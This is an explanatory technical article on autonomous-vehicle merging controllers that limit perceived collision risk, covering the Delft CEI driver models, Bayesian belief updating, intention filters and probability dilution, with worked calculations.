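# Autonomous vehicle controllers that limit perceived collision risk using a belief about other drivers' plans

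## What the controller does and the merging problem it addresses

A car merges when it joins a road that already carries traffic, typically from an on-ramp whose lane soon ends. Traffic researchers call the joining car the merging vehicle and the car already on the road the through-lane vehicle. The through-lane vehicle has the right of way, but its driver may speed up or slow down to help settle who goes first. In an automated car, the controller is the software that sets acceleration, braking and steering. One type of controller estimates where the other car might be over the next few seconds, uses that estimate to compute the probability of a collision, and changes the automated car's motion when the probability exceeds a limit.

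In *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) simulate a small version of the merging problem. Two cars, each 4.5 metres long, approach a merge point about 50 metres away. One travels at 10 metres per second, and the other travels at 9 metres per second with a head start of 1.2 metres. If neither changes speed, they will overlap by a metre at the merge point after roughly five seconds.

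The automated car's sensors measure the present positions and speeds of the cars around it, but not what the other driver will do in the next five seconds. That depends partly on what the driver sees the automated car do in the meantime. The controller therefore has to work with a range of possible futures, and it needs a rule for how much of that range its own path may lead to a collision in.

The room left once one car has gone ahead also matters. The gap is the distance from the leader's rear bumper to the follower's front bumper. The headway is the gap plus the leader's length, so a gap of 6 metres behind a 4.5-metre car is a headway of 10.5 metres. Published figures use both measures, and at low speeds the difference is large enough to mislead readers.

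### One pass through the loop

Siebinga and colleagues' loop describes a human driver, but a vehicle controller based on it would follow the same steps.

The controller starts with a plan of the car's own positions over the next few seconds, which it treats as certain. In the 2023 version, the plan reaches four seconds ahead and is at first based only on a desired speed and a preference for gentle acceleration, without accounting for the other car.

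The controller next measures the other vehicle's position and speed and uses them to update its belief, which is a set of probability distributions over that vehicle's future positions. Each distribution, called a belief point, covers one future moment. The 2023 version keeps sixteen belief points, a quarter of a second apart. The distributions are narrow for the near future, because in half a second a car cannot get far from where its present speed would take it, and wide four seconds out, because the driver may have braked or accelerated by then.

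For each belief point, the controller then takes its planned position at that moment and works out which positions of the other vehicle would result in a collision. The share of the belief point's probability that falls within this range is the collision probability for that moment. The perceived risk is the highest of these probabilities across the plan. It is "perceived" because it depends entirely on the belief. If the belief is wrong, the true probability may be much higher or lower, and the calculation will not show this.

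Last, the controller compares the perceived risk with a threshold. The car keeps its existing plan unless the risk exceeds the threshold, in which case the controller computes a new plan whose perceived risk is within it. The car travelling at 10 metres per second, for example, might brake a little and arrive second, or accelerate and arrive clear ahead.

The new plan changes the automated car's motion, which the other driver can see. If the automated car slows, the other driver has reason to expect to go first and may stop slowing down. That changes what the automated car observes on the next pass. The simulation makes twenty passes a second, so the two vehicles settle who goes first through many small adjustments, without either one computing the whole negotiation in advance.

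The default threshold in the 2023 simulations was 0.5. This is the level of perceived collision risk that triggers the controller to act, not an accident rate. A perceived risk of 0.5 at a moment three seconds away means that the current plan would have an even chance of ending in a collision at that moment if nobody changed anything, and the controller still has time to change it.

Some versions add a lower threshold for perceived risk. When the risk has stayed below it for long enough, the controller treats the conflict as over and the car returns to its normal speed. Without this threshold, nothing would trigger a new plan after a car had braked to let another go first, and it could keep driving slowly on an empty road indefinitely.

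### Why simpler designs struggle

The obvious alternative is to predict the path of every other car, then plan a path that avoids them all. This fails in dense traffic. When the cars in the target lane are close together, their predicted paths leave no gap to merge into, so the planner can't find a path. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem.

*Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that even perfect predictions of the other cars' paths would not solve this problem, because in dense traffic the merging car has to get another driver to make room. A driver who would slow down on seeing the car edge over is forecast never to slow down, so staying put may be the only plan that avoids a collision.

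*ALGAMES* (2021), a paper on a fast solver for planning problems with several interacting vehicles, measures this in simulation. The baseline planner assumed that the other cars would hold constant speed and treated their predicted paths as immovable obstacles. From 100 random starting positions, it froze in 85% of the simulations. A planner that solved for all the vehicles' paths together merged in 96%. Each simulation lasted six seconds, so "froze" means that the car had not merged by then. Some of those cars might have found an opening later, though a car on a ramp that ends may have little more than six seconds to merge.

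Another way to avoid forecasting is to plan for the worst. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) applies this approach to merging. The automated car merges only if the gap is long enough to avoid a collision even if the car ahead brakes to a stop while the car behind accelerates. The merge is then safe as long as the assumptions about reaction times and braking hold. But at rush hour a gap that long may never appear, leaving the car waiting on the ramp.

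An optimistic planner has the opposite fault: it assumes that the through-lane driver will yield, and pulls out. If the driver speeds up or has not noticed, both cars reach the merge point together, with little road left for the planner to correct its error. *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) simulates a highway merge in which the automated car faces either a cautious driver or an aggressive one and forms a belief about which it has met. The car merges ahead of the cautious driver and behind the aggressive one, whereas a planner that assumed every driver was cautious would have pulled out in front of both.

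Interaction-aware controllers take account of how other drivers will respond to what the vehicle does. They usually contain a driver model, a mathematical description of how a human driver behaves, which is used to predict the response to each manoeuvre under consideration. Siebinga (2024), in *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic*, a doctoral thesis that Nissan co-funded, argues that current models make interactions over-conservative and sometimes awkward because they describe a driver who only responds to the automated car. This explains the awkwardness better than the over-conservatism, since a car that expects other drivers always to react to it has, if anything, a reason to push in. The freezing measured in *ALGAMES* looks like a more direct cause of timid merging.

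A car that uses a belief and a risk threshold can still freeze. If the belief stays too uncertain, every plan that passes through the merge point carries too much perceived risk, and the car waits as it would with a fixed forecast. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026) start from this problem in *When to Probe and When to Act*, arguing that a fixed safety margin can produce deadlock even when prediction improves, so long as substantial uncertainty remains. Their controller estimates a hidden trait of the other driver, such as aggressiveness. While the estimate is uncertain, the controller keeps a larger margin and favours movements likely to draw an informative reaction. As the estimate becomes more certain, the controller reduces the margin and the car proceeds with the merge.

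### Two lineages

Two groups of researchers arrived at this structure with different purposes, and their results answer different questions.

The Delft group developed the Communication-Enabled Interaction (CEI) framework to explain how people drive. It models both drivers at once, giving each a plan, a belief, a perceived risk and a means of communicating, usually the vehicle's motion but possibly an indicator or a horn. Siebinga and colleagues criticise what they call the one-way interaction assumption, under which the modelled driver responds to traffic that never responds back. They argue that this is tolerable for a car following another down a lane, but that merging drivers respond to each other, and combining two one-way models leaves out what each driver expects the other to do.

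Siebinga and colleagues also reject game theory, the usual tool for modelling two parties at once. In its standard form, game theory assumes that each driver maximises some measure of benefit and knows at least part of what the other driver wants. Experiments on simple economic games and on driving have found that people do not maximise in this way. The researchers instead use an idea from Herbert Simon, who argued that people lack the capacity to optimise all the time and look for an option that is good enough. He called this satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

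Under the risk threshold, the driver satisfices by accepting any plan that feels safe enough and saves effort by reconsidering only when the current plan no longer does. Siebinga later found some support for this in a simulator experiment with nine pairs of drivers. They held their acceleration roughly constant until something prompted a change, then held the new value. The participants watched the road from above and could not steer, so the finding concerns speed control in a much simplified merge.

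Simon's reason for satisficing does not apply to an automated vehicle, because its computer can optimise at every step. The vehicle might still have a reason to satisfice, since Siebinga suggests that other road users may not understand, and so may not accept, automated driving that differs too much from human driving. The simulator experiment did not test this hypothesis.

Control engineers started with a vehicle to steer and a safety requirement to meet. They wrote the requirement as a chance constraint, which keeps the probability of an unwanted event, such as a collision, below a stated value. The planner then searches for the best path that satisfies the constraint. The 2019 controller that distinguished cautious drivers from aggressive ones takes this approach. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (Börve, Murgovski and Laine, 2025) does too, and compares three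 ways of writing the chance constraint in simulations of an unregulated intersection and a lane change in dense highway traffic. Wang and colleagues use a related constraint that limits the average severity of the worst outcomes as well as their probability.

A CEI model and a chance-constrained planner both have a belief, a collision probability and a limit. The limit in a CEI model is a trait of a particular driver, which a researcher estimates from that person's behavior, whereas an engineer chooses the limit in a chance-constrained planner. A CEI model is judged by whether it drives as people do, including when they drive badly, and a chance-constrained planner by whether the car completes its maneuver without hitting anything, so a good score on one test is no evidence about the other.

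### Whether anyone has put one in a vehicle

Siebinga is explicit that the CEI model "should not be used for direct control in automated driving". The model reproduces human behaviour, and human behaviour in the simulator included collisions. He proposes three indirect uses on board a vehicle:

- **Prediction.** The vehicle's own controller takes the place of one of the two modelled drivers, and the model forecasts how the other will respond to a proposed manoeuvre. Siebinga concedes that this brings back the one-way assumption the framework set out to remove.
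- **Evaluation.** The model estimates how risky a proposed manoeuvre would seem to the other driver, so that the controller can choose a less alarming one.
- **Tactical control.** The model picks the gap or decides whether to yield, and a conventional controller carries out the decision while giving priority to safety.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which a CEI model controlled a vehicle that interacted with a real person, on a road or in a simulator. Siebinga, Mohammad and Zgonnikov (2025) present the most realistic version of the model in *Modeling Human Driver Behavior During Highway Merging Using the Communication-Enabled Interaction Framework*, adding steering and a proper merge lane. They ran it 900 times with the model driving both cars and identified slow runtimes as an obstacle to using such models for planning in a moving vehicle.

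In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), from the same Delft department, tested an automated car with human drivers, but not with a CEI-based controller. They had 20 people merge in a virtual-reality simulator with each other and, without being told, with the automated car. The car ran an older, influential controller by Sadigh and colleagues, which plans using a model of the other driver's rewards and has no CEI component. The automated car was involved in 11 of the 14 collisions, but the difference from the human pairs was not statistically significant. Participants also looked at the automated car for significantly longer. Scarì and colleagues found few earlier tests with human drivers to compare this with, and judged most of them rudimentary.

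De Groot, Bertipaglia and colleagues (2025), in *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation*, built a prototype car whose chance-constrained planner limits the joint probability of hitting pedestrians and cyclists, and drove it on a closed track. Their work shows that such a planner can run in a full-sized vehicle, but it does not test a merge with another driver. The newest evidence on merging comes from 5,000 simulations by Wang and colleagues, in which their controller collided in 1.2% of lane merges, or about one in eighty. This was the lowest rate among the methods they compared.

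The closest experiment to a physical merge involving a person used miniature cars. In *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025), a small automated car had about 15 metres to find the one "friendly" car in a line of traffic. A person partly controlled the friendly car and was told to open a gap if and only if the automated car tried to merge in front of it. The experiment ran 12 trials for each method. The automated car's controller learns the other cars' driving parameters as it drives, but the experiment did not test a CEI model.

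## Forming a belief about where the other vehicle will be

A useful belief covers what the other driver might plausibly do without being so broad that it gives the controller no information. The three published CEI models derive this belief from the other vehicle's motion alone. Other controllers start from a short list of the driver's possible intentions or from a neural network trained on recorded traffic.

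### The 2023 belief

In the 2023 model, each of the sixteen belief points is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution defined by its mean and standard deviation. About 99.7% of a Gaussian's probability lies within three standard deviations of the mean, and Siebinga and colleagues use this fact to convert physical limits into standard deviations.

If a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, the mean of a new belief point four seconds ahead is 40 metres further on, where the car would be if it held its speed. At the simulation's maximum acceleration of 2.5 m/s², the car could get 20 metres beyond that. The model treats those 20 metres as three standard deviations, so the standard deviation starts at 6.7 metres. The model drops each belief point when its time arrives and adds a new one at the far end.

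The model revises every belief point twenty times a second using the other car's observed speed. It applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the old probability of each possible position by the probability of the observation if that position were correct, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

Let $p$ be the distance the other car will cover in the next $t$ seconds, with a prior mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. A car that will cover $p$ metres in that time is probably moving at about $p/t$ now, so the model gives the observed speed $v$ a Gaussian distribution with mean $p/t$ and standard deviation $\sigma = a_c t/6$, where $a_c$ is the largest comfortable acceleration, 1 m/s². This $\sigma$ follows from the same three-standard-deviation rule. Accelerating at $a_c$ for $t$ seconds changes the average speed by $a_c t/2$, and $\sigma$ is a third of that.

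Multiplying the two Gaussians and collecting the terms in $p$ gives another Gaussian, with variance and mean

$$\sigma_1^2 = \frac{\sigma^2\sigma_0^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_0^2/t^2}, \qquad \mu_1 = \frac{\mu_0\,\sigma^2 + v\,\sigma_0^2/t}{\sigma^2+\sigma_0^2/t^2}.$$

Suppose the sensors now measure 9.5 metres per second. At that speed the car would cover 38 metres in four seconds, and the model's standard deviation for that estimate is 2.7 metres. That is much smaller than the prior's 6.7 metres, so the observation gets 86% of the weight. The updated belief has a mean of 38.3 metres and a standard deviation of 2.5 metres.

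In the term containing $v$, the published paper's formula for the mean has $\sigma^2$ where the derivation gives $\sigma_0^2$. *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023), the paper's preprint, has the same discrepancy. In the example, the printed formula would put the car 5.8 metres down the road after four seconds, which is far too short a distance for a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second. It is presumably a misprint, since simulated drivers with that belief could hardly have merged as sensibly as they did. The printed formula for the variance is correct.

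In the example, a single observation narrows the belief from the prior, which allowed for anything the car could physically do, to only what a driver would comfortably do. A car that braked at the full 2.5 m/s² would stop after 20 metres, which the updated belief puts more than seven standard deviations from the mean. The model therefore treats hard braking as practically impossible after a twentieth of a second of ordinary driving.

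### Why repeated readings make the belief overconfident

After $n$ updates with the same $t$, the variance satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_n^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} + \frac{n}{t^2\sigma^2}.$$

One second of driving gives twenty readings. With $t$ held at four seconds, they reduce the standard deviation to about 0.6 metres. In the model, the remaining time also decreases, so each later reading gets more weight. A belief point that entered at four seconds and is now three seconds away would have a standard deviation of just over 0.4 metres.

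A standard deviation of 0.6 metres is far too narrow by the model's own assumptions. A driver who changes speed at a comfortable 1 m/s² ends up 8 metres from the constant-speed forecast after four seconds, which is more than thirteen standard deviations. Even a barely noticeable 0.25 m/s² would put the car more than three standard deviations away.

The formula wrongly treats the readings as independent, as if each came from a different driver. The 2023 model has no measurement noise, so the spread around each reading represents what the driver may do over the next few seconds. Twenty readings of a steady speed are very weak evidence of whether the driver will brake two seconds from now, but the formula averages that uncertainty away.

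Overconfidence also makes the belief slow to change. The weight given to a new reading falls from 86% for the first to about 5% for the twenty-first. If the other car suddenly slows by 1 metre per second, the four-second forecast should move back by roughly 4 metres, but the first reading after the change moves it by only 0.2 metres.

In the preprint, Siebinga and colleagues acknowledge a related fault in which every update narrows the belief, even when the new reading contradicts it. In their example, a driver alternates between accelerating and braking. An observer should continue to consider all possibilities, but the modelled observer grows more certain while the mean of its belief shifts back and forth. They leave open how to fix this.

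### A memory of recent acceleration

*A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024) presents the next version of the model. It rebuilds the belief at every step from the other car's current position and speed and a memory of its accelerations over the past four seconds, so certainty no longer accumulates. The belief covers the next six seconds, again with four points per second.

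The average remembered acceleration sets the mean: the model assumes that the car will go on accelerating or braking at that rate. The variance of the expected acceleration is

$$\sigma_a^2 = \left(\tfrac{1}{3}a_c\right)^2 + \mathrm{var}(M_a),$$

where $M_a$ is the set of remembered accelerations. For a driver who has held a steady speed, the second term is zero and $\sigma_a$ is 0.33 m/s². For one who has spent half of the past four seconds accelerating at 1 m/s² and the other half braking at 1 m/s², it is 1.05 m/s². The average acceleration is zero in both cases, so the two beliefs have the same centre, but the erratic driver's is about three times as wide. This answers the preprint's example.

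A driver who has just begun to brake falls between these cases. After three steady seconds and one second of braking at 1 m/s², the remembered average is only −0.25 m/s², so the forecast underestimates the braking. If the braking continues for four more seconds, the car will end up 6 metres short of the mean forecast. But the change in behaviour has also widened the belief, to a standard deviation of about 4.4 metres at four seconds, so the car's actual position is well within its range.

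These position figures use a corrected formula. The published article and its preprint, *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023), both give the variance of a belief point $t$ seconds ahead as $\tfrac{1}{2}t^2\sigma_a^2$. That expression is in metres squared per second squared, but a variance of position must be in metres squared. Acceleration $a$ moves a car by $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$, so the standard deviation of position should be $\tfrac{1}{2}t^2\sigma_a$. For a steady driver, this gives 2.7 metres at four seconds ahead, while the printed formula gives 0.9 metres. The two formulas agree at 1.4 seconds, and beyond that the printed one gives too narrow a spread. The public simulation code would show which formula produced the published results.

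In the 2024 model, the driver also perceives the other car's speed imperfectly. At each step, the perceived speed moves halfway from its old value to the true one and picks up a small random error. With the published settings, the error is typically about 0.15 metres per second, which shifts a four-second forecast by about 0.6 metres. Siebinga and colleagues added the error because people in their simulator sometimes accelerated and sometimes braked in identical starting conditions, which misjudging the other car's speed could explain. The error shifts the centre of the belief without widening it, so the modelled driver does not allow for its own misjudgements.

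### Two Gaussians, one for the unexpected

The 2024 model makes each belief point an equal mixture of two Gaussians with the same mean, a narrow one for comfortable driving and a wide one for surprises such as emergency braking, a slow reaction or a misperception by the other driver. A single Gaussian wide enough to include emergency braking would give nearly the same probability to likely and unlikely positions, while one narrow enough to distinguish them would practically exclude emergency braking.

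The published equation multiplies the variance of the first Gaussian by a scaling factor of 3 to get the second, which makes the standard deviation 1.7 times as large. For the steady driver at four seconds, the standard deviations are 2.7 and 4.6 metres. The mixture puts about 4% of its probability beyond the limits of comfortable driving, compared with 0.3% for the narrow Gaussian alone.

Siebinga and colleagues say their 2025 highway model follows the earlier design, but they describe the two standard deviations as $\sigma$ and $3\sigma$. They also define $\sigma$ as $\tfrac{1}{2}a_c t^2$, which is the whole comfortable range, whereas the 2024 model used a third of it. The table compares the three versions at four seconds, for a steadily driven car and a comfortable acceleration of 1 m/s².

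| Model | How far the belief reaches | Standard deviation at 4 s | Second, wider Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 s, 16 points | 6.7 m at first, 2.5 m after one reading | None |
| 2024 | 6 s, 24 points | 2.7 m (corrected formula) | 4.6 m |
| 2025 | 7 s, 350 points | 8 m | 24 m |

If the 2025 mixture is also an equal one, more than half of its probability lies outside the range of comfortable driving, whatever the value of $a_c$. That is hard to reconcile with a wide component meant for rare events. Siebinga and colleagues report that they needed both Gaussians to get realistic gaps, and suggest that people may keep larger margins than are likely to be physically necessary. This result supports having a wide component more than it supports this particular width, because they chose or tuned the parameters by hand to resemble human driving. A wider belief also does not always make the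 modelled driver more cautious, since it can either raise or lower the computed collision probability.

### Lanes and the probability of merging

The 2023 and 2024 models run on a track where each car's path is fixed, so the only uncertainty is how far the car will be along that path. On a real on-ramp, the through-lane driver also has to judge when the other car will change lanes. The 2025 model handles this by keeping a copy of the position distribution for each lane and multiplying each by a weight between 0 and 1.

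The vehicle's current lane always has a weight of 1. For a vehicle in the through lane, the merge lane has a weight of 0 because nobody expects the vehicle to move onto the ramp. For a merging vehicle, the weight of the through lane depends on whether the lane change appears to have begun, which the model judges by whether the car's heading is more than 1.1 degrees off the direction of the road. Once the change has begun, the model treats a full lane change as lasting three seconds, calculates the time remaining from the car's sideways position, and raises the weight steadily to 1 over that time.

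Before the car turns, the model allows five seconds, which amounts to expecting the change to start within two. It also multiplies the weight by a merging probability that rises along the ramp,

$$p_m = 1 - e^{-4(\mu/L)^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the car's expected position along the merge lane and $L$ is the lane's length. The probability is 63% at the halfway point and 98% at the end.

In the simulations, the merging car starts 130 metres before the end of a 300-metre lane. Suppose it is in the middle of that lane, travelling at 70 km/h, and has not yet turned. For a point two seconds ahead, the through lane gets a weight of 0.4 from the timing rule and 0.86 from the merging probability, which multiply to 0.34. As soon as the heading passes 1.1 degrees, the weight rises to 0.67. A slight movement of the steering wheel can therefore sharply change the through-lane driver's belief. This may be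 reasonable, because a car that has begun to turn is much more likely to merge, but the jump occurs at a hand-picked angle.

The weights for the two lanes can add up to more than one, so they are not probabilities of being in one lane or the other. A merging car midway through its lane change counts almost fully in both. This weighting is cautious, and it suits a vehicle that occupies parts of two lanes for a second or two.

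The model also accounts for temporary acceleration. A car on a ramp may accelerate hard to reach highway speed, and extrapolating that acceleration over seven seconds would put the car implausibly far ahead. The modelled driver therefore assumes that the other car will stop accelerating once it reaches the desired speed, which is the same for both drivers.

### Beliefs about what the driver intends

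All three models centre their forecast on a single future. Siebinga and colleagues list this as an assumption to revisit in more realistic traffic. A driver who sees a car merging may make room or close the gap, but is less likely to do something in between.

An intention filter represents that choice directly, with a probability for each of a few intentions, such as yielding or proceeding, and a driver model that predicts the acceleration under each. In *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), the driver is either cautious, dropping below the merging car's speed to open a gap, or aggressive, speeding up to close it. The filter calculates the driver's acceleration from the change in speed between two readings, then updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule.

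Here is one update with illustrative numbers. The filter starts at even odds. Its driver models predict that a yielding driver will brake at 1 m/s² and a proceeding driver will accelerate at 0.5 m/s², with actual accelerations scattered around either figure with a standard deviation of 1 m/s². The sensors then show the car braking at 0.6 m/s². Leaving out a constant common to both, the likelihood of that reading is

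- $e^{-0.4^2/2} = 0.92$ if the driver is yielding
- $e^{-1.1^2/2} = 0.55$ if the driver is proceeding

The probability of yielding rises from 50% to 0.92/(0.92 + 0.55), or 63%.

The controller predicts positions from intentions by running each driver model forward. A car starting at 10 metres per second would travel 32 metres in four seconds under the predicted braking and 44 metres under the predicted acceleration, so the belief has a peak near each distance. A single Gaussian with the same average would be centred at about 36.5 metres, where the car is unlikely to be under either intention.

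The independence problem also arises here, because Zhu and colleagues assume that the scatter in the driver's acceleration is independent from one step to the next. Twenty identical readings over one second would then move the example from even odds to about 36,000 to 1 in favour of yielding, although the driver may have eased off the accelerator for some other reason. *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (2021) treats yielding and proceeding as follower and leader roles that stay fixed throughout the merge, so the belief can approach certainty. A partial remedy is to let the intention change. If the filter allows a 5% chance that the driver switches between readings, the probability it assigns to either intention before a new reading can never exceed 95%.

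The filter can also become certain of an intention the driver doesn't have, because Bayes' rule divides the probability among the listed intentions only. If the driver is looking at a phone and neither yielding nor competing, the filter must still divide all of its probability between yielding and competing. Observations also can't distinguish the two intentions while both driver models predict the same behaviour. In Zhu and colleagues' model, both types of driver cruise until the automated car is close enough ahead to affect them. Some controllers therefore make small movements to provoke a reaction.

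In return, the approach needs little data and gives an estimate that an engineer can read. Some evidence suggests that the updating is useful. *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (2025) reports that, in 500 simulations each of a merge and an intersection, using Bayes' rule to update the estimate of other drivers' intentions improved the performance of both planning methods tested.

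Some designs do not update the belief gradually. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Aware Behavior Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Validated with Real Traffic Data*, train a classifier on recorded traffic that uses current positions and speeds to estimate the probability that a driver will yield. If the probability exceeds 85%, the planner uses a driver model fitted to cases where the rear car let the merging car in; otherwise, it uses a model fitted to cases where the rear car did not. The high cut-off makes the planner less likely to count on a gap that will not open. But estimates of 84% and 86% lead to opposite forecasts, and the planner then ignores the remaining uncertainty.

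### Learned predictors

A neural network trained on recorded traffic can predict several possible trajectories for each vehicle and assign each trajectory a probability. *CogDrive* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives each trajectory a Gaussian at every future moment and adds the Gaussians together, weighted by the trajectories' probabilities. The result has the same form as a belief over intentions, except that the network learns the alternatives and their movements from data. It takes in the lane map and the recent paths of all surrounding vehicles, so it can forecast turns and interactions that a constant-speed rule would miss.

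Trajectory-prediction networks are weak in unusual cases. Close interactions make up a small part of most driving data, and dangerous ones an even smaller part, so a network can score well on average while failing to predict them. Some types of network also suffer from mode collapse, where the predicted trajectories are only slight variations on the most common behaviour. A controller could then receive six forecasts that all show the other driver yielding. To counter this, Huang and colleagues sort interactions in the training data into yielding, neutral and aggressive, based on how the direction from one vehicle to the other changes as they pass, and train the network to tell them apart.

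The Gaussian rules of the CEI models cannot produce forecasts as detailed as the learned predictor's, but they need no training data, and anyone can trace a strange forecast back to a speed, an acceleration or one of a few parameters. That matters for a model meant to explain how people drive. For a vehicle in mixed traffic, the learned predictor's range of forecasts is more useful, provided that its probabilities are reliable.

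### How a bad belief shows in the vehicle's behaviour

A belief that is too narrow and centred in the wrong place makes a car react late. The controller computes almost no risk and keeps its plan, then brakes hard or swerves once the forecast matches what the other car is doing. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) reports that two of the comparison planners collided in a simulated on-ramp merge after overconfidently predicting that an uncooperative driver would yield.

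A car hesitates when its belief about another driver's plan keeps switching. Huang and colleagues point out that the likeliest trajectory from a learned predictor can change abruptly, and that conventional planners then produce unstable or discontinuous paths. The car would appear to start a merge, abandon it and start again. A filter that carries its estimate over from one reading to the next reduces this switching. Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, use such a filter to forecast whether a highway driver will keep to the lane or move left or right, and find that it reduces abrupt changes of prediction. The drawback is a slower response when the driver does change course.

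Two drivers can also mislead each other. The preprint reports that in one starting condition of the 2024 study, a simulated driver came to a complete stop in two of ten runs. That driver had first accelerated, and the other had begun braking in response. Then the first driver braked too, and a standstill was the only safe solution left. None of the human drivers stopped completely. Siebinga and colleagues suspect that the cause is either the noise in perceived speed or the way the model turns observed motion into a belief.

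The 2025 model was extremely sensitive to the same noise. Too little made the same car go first every time in some starting conditions, and too much made the cars collide unrealistically often. Siebinga and colleagues propose linking the width of the belief to the uncertainty in perceived speed, so that watching a car for longer would make its speed more certain. This would be a proper use of repeated readings, which narrow down a car's current speed but are little help in predicting what its driver will do next.

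Engineers can check whether a belief is overconfident by comparing it with recorded traffic. They call a predictor calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen, so that drivers given a 70% chance of changing lanes do so about 70% of the time. Kılınç and colleagues adjust their filter's probabilities to improve calibration, and warn that treating filled-in sensor data as if it had been observed can cause overconfidence. Their data come from German highways on sunny days. A predictor calibrated on such traffic may still be badly wrong about a contested merge in the rain, and the error would barely change an average taken over thousands of uneventful kilometres.

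## Calculating the perceived collision risk

The collision probability at each future moment depends on the range of positions where the other car would overlap with the automated car's planned position. Siebinga and colleagues call the ends of this range the bounds of collision.

On a straight lane, two cars of length $L$ overlap when their centres are less than $L$ apart. If the plan puts the automated car's centre at $x$, the bounds are $x-L$ and $x+L$. For a Gaussian belief point with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the collision probability is

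$$p_c = \Phi\left(\frac{x+L-\mu}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{x-L-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The first term is the probability that the other car is behind the far bound, and the second removes the cases where it is too far back to touch. Where two roads meet at an angle, the bounds also depend on the geometry. The track in the 2023 simulation turns abruptly at the merge point, which caused trouble for the planner, so it used a linear approximation of the bounds there.

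### Why a vaguer belief can lower the risk

Suppose two 4.5-metre cars are on an exact collision course, so that $\mu = x$ and the formula reduces to $2\Phi(L/\sigma) - 1$. After one speed reading, the 2023 model's belief about the other car's position four seconds ahead has a standard deviation of 2.5 metres, which gives a collision probability of 0.93. Before that reading, the standard deviation is 6.7 metres and the probability is 0.50, the model's default threshold. Both beliefs are centred on a collision, but the wider one puts more probability on positions where the cars would miss.

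This effect is called probability dilution. Extra spread can also raise the perceived risk. If the belief is centred on a position where the cars would miss each other, extra spread first moves probability into the collision range, and only further spread dilutes it.

| Standard deviation of the belief | Risk on an exact collision course | Risk if the other car's expected centre is 10 m away |
|---|---|---|
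| 2.5 m | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| 6.7 m | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 10 m | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 20 m | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 40 m | 0.09 | 0.09 |

In the last row, the two risks are the same because the belief is so vague that where the car is heading hardly affects them. The collision range is 9 metres wide however vague the belief is, so it must contain only a small share of the probability when the distribution is very wide.

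Whether this is a fault depends on where the spread comes from. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) gives the example of a tumbling satellite on a certain collision course whose operator can only fire a thruster in a random direction. A stronger random push makes a collision less likely. Recomputing the same two orbits from worse tracking data would also lower the calculated probability, but without making a collision any less likely.

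A belief about another driver mixes both kinds of uncertainty. A driver who may still brake, coast or accelerate really is less likely to end up in any particular 9-metre stretch of road, so a low probability is correct. But the driver may have already decided, in which case part of the belief's spread reflects the controller's lack of information about that decision. Another part depends on a number that a researcher chose.

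### How far ahead the highway model can see a collision

Dilution has a large effect in the 2025 highway model, where the plan covers seven seconds. Each belief point combines two Gaussians, with standard deviations $\sigma = \tfrac{1}{2}a_ct^2$ and $3\sigma$. The cars are 4.4 metres long, and the merging driver's threshold averages 0.625. The published paper doesn't give the comfortable acceleration $a_c$ or the weights of the two Gaussians, so the figures here assume 1 m/s² and equal weights, as in the earlier models.

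The highest collision risk that the model can compute for a moment $t$ seconds ahead is the risk on an exact collision course:

$$R_{\max}(t) = \Phi\left(\frac{4.4}{\sigma}\right) + \Phi\left(\frac{4.4}{3\sigma}\right) - 1.$$

| Seconds ahead | 1 | 2 | 2.4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible risk | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

Only belief points within about 2.4 seconds can reach the threshold. A plan that leads straight into the other car in four seconds gets a risk of at most 0.28, so the driver keeps following it. New plans are limited to three quarters of the threshold, but that extends the range only to about three seconds. The rest of the seven-second plan still affects the choice of speed and steering, but collision risk there cannot rule a plan out.

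The range depends on the assumptions. Halving the comfortable acceleration would extend the range to 3.4 seconds, and doubling the acceleration would cut it to 1.7. The narrow Gaussian alone would give 3.1 seconds. With the 2024 model's smaller spreads (using the corrected formula), the same threshold could be reached up to 4.8 seconds ahead, about twice as far. The wider belief therefore leads to larger gaps at close range but reduces how far ahead the threshold can be reached.

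A car's controller recomputes the risk many times a second, and the belief about any given moment narrows as that moment approaches. Dilution therefore delays the warning but does not suppress it. The delay still limits the driver's options. In 2.4 seconds, braking at the model's maximum of 6 m/s² shifts a car by about 17 metres relative to its original plan, but accelerating at the maximum of 1.5 m/s² shifts it by only 4.3 metres, just under a car length. A driver who first notices the conflict with 2.4 seconds left can drop back but can't get clear by speeding up unless the other driver helps.

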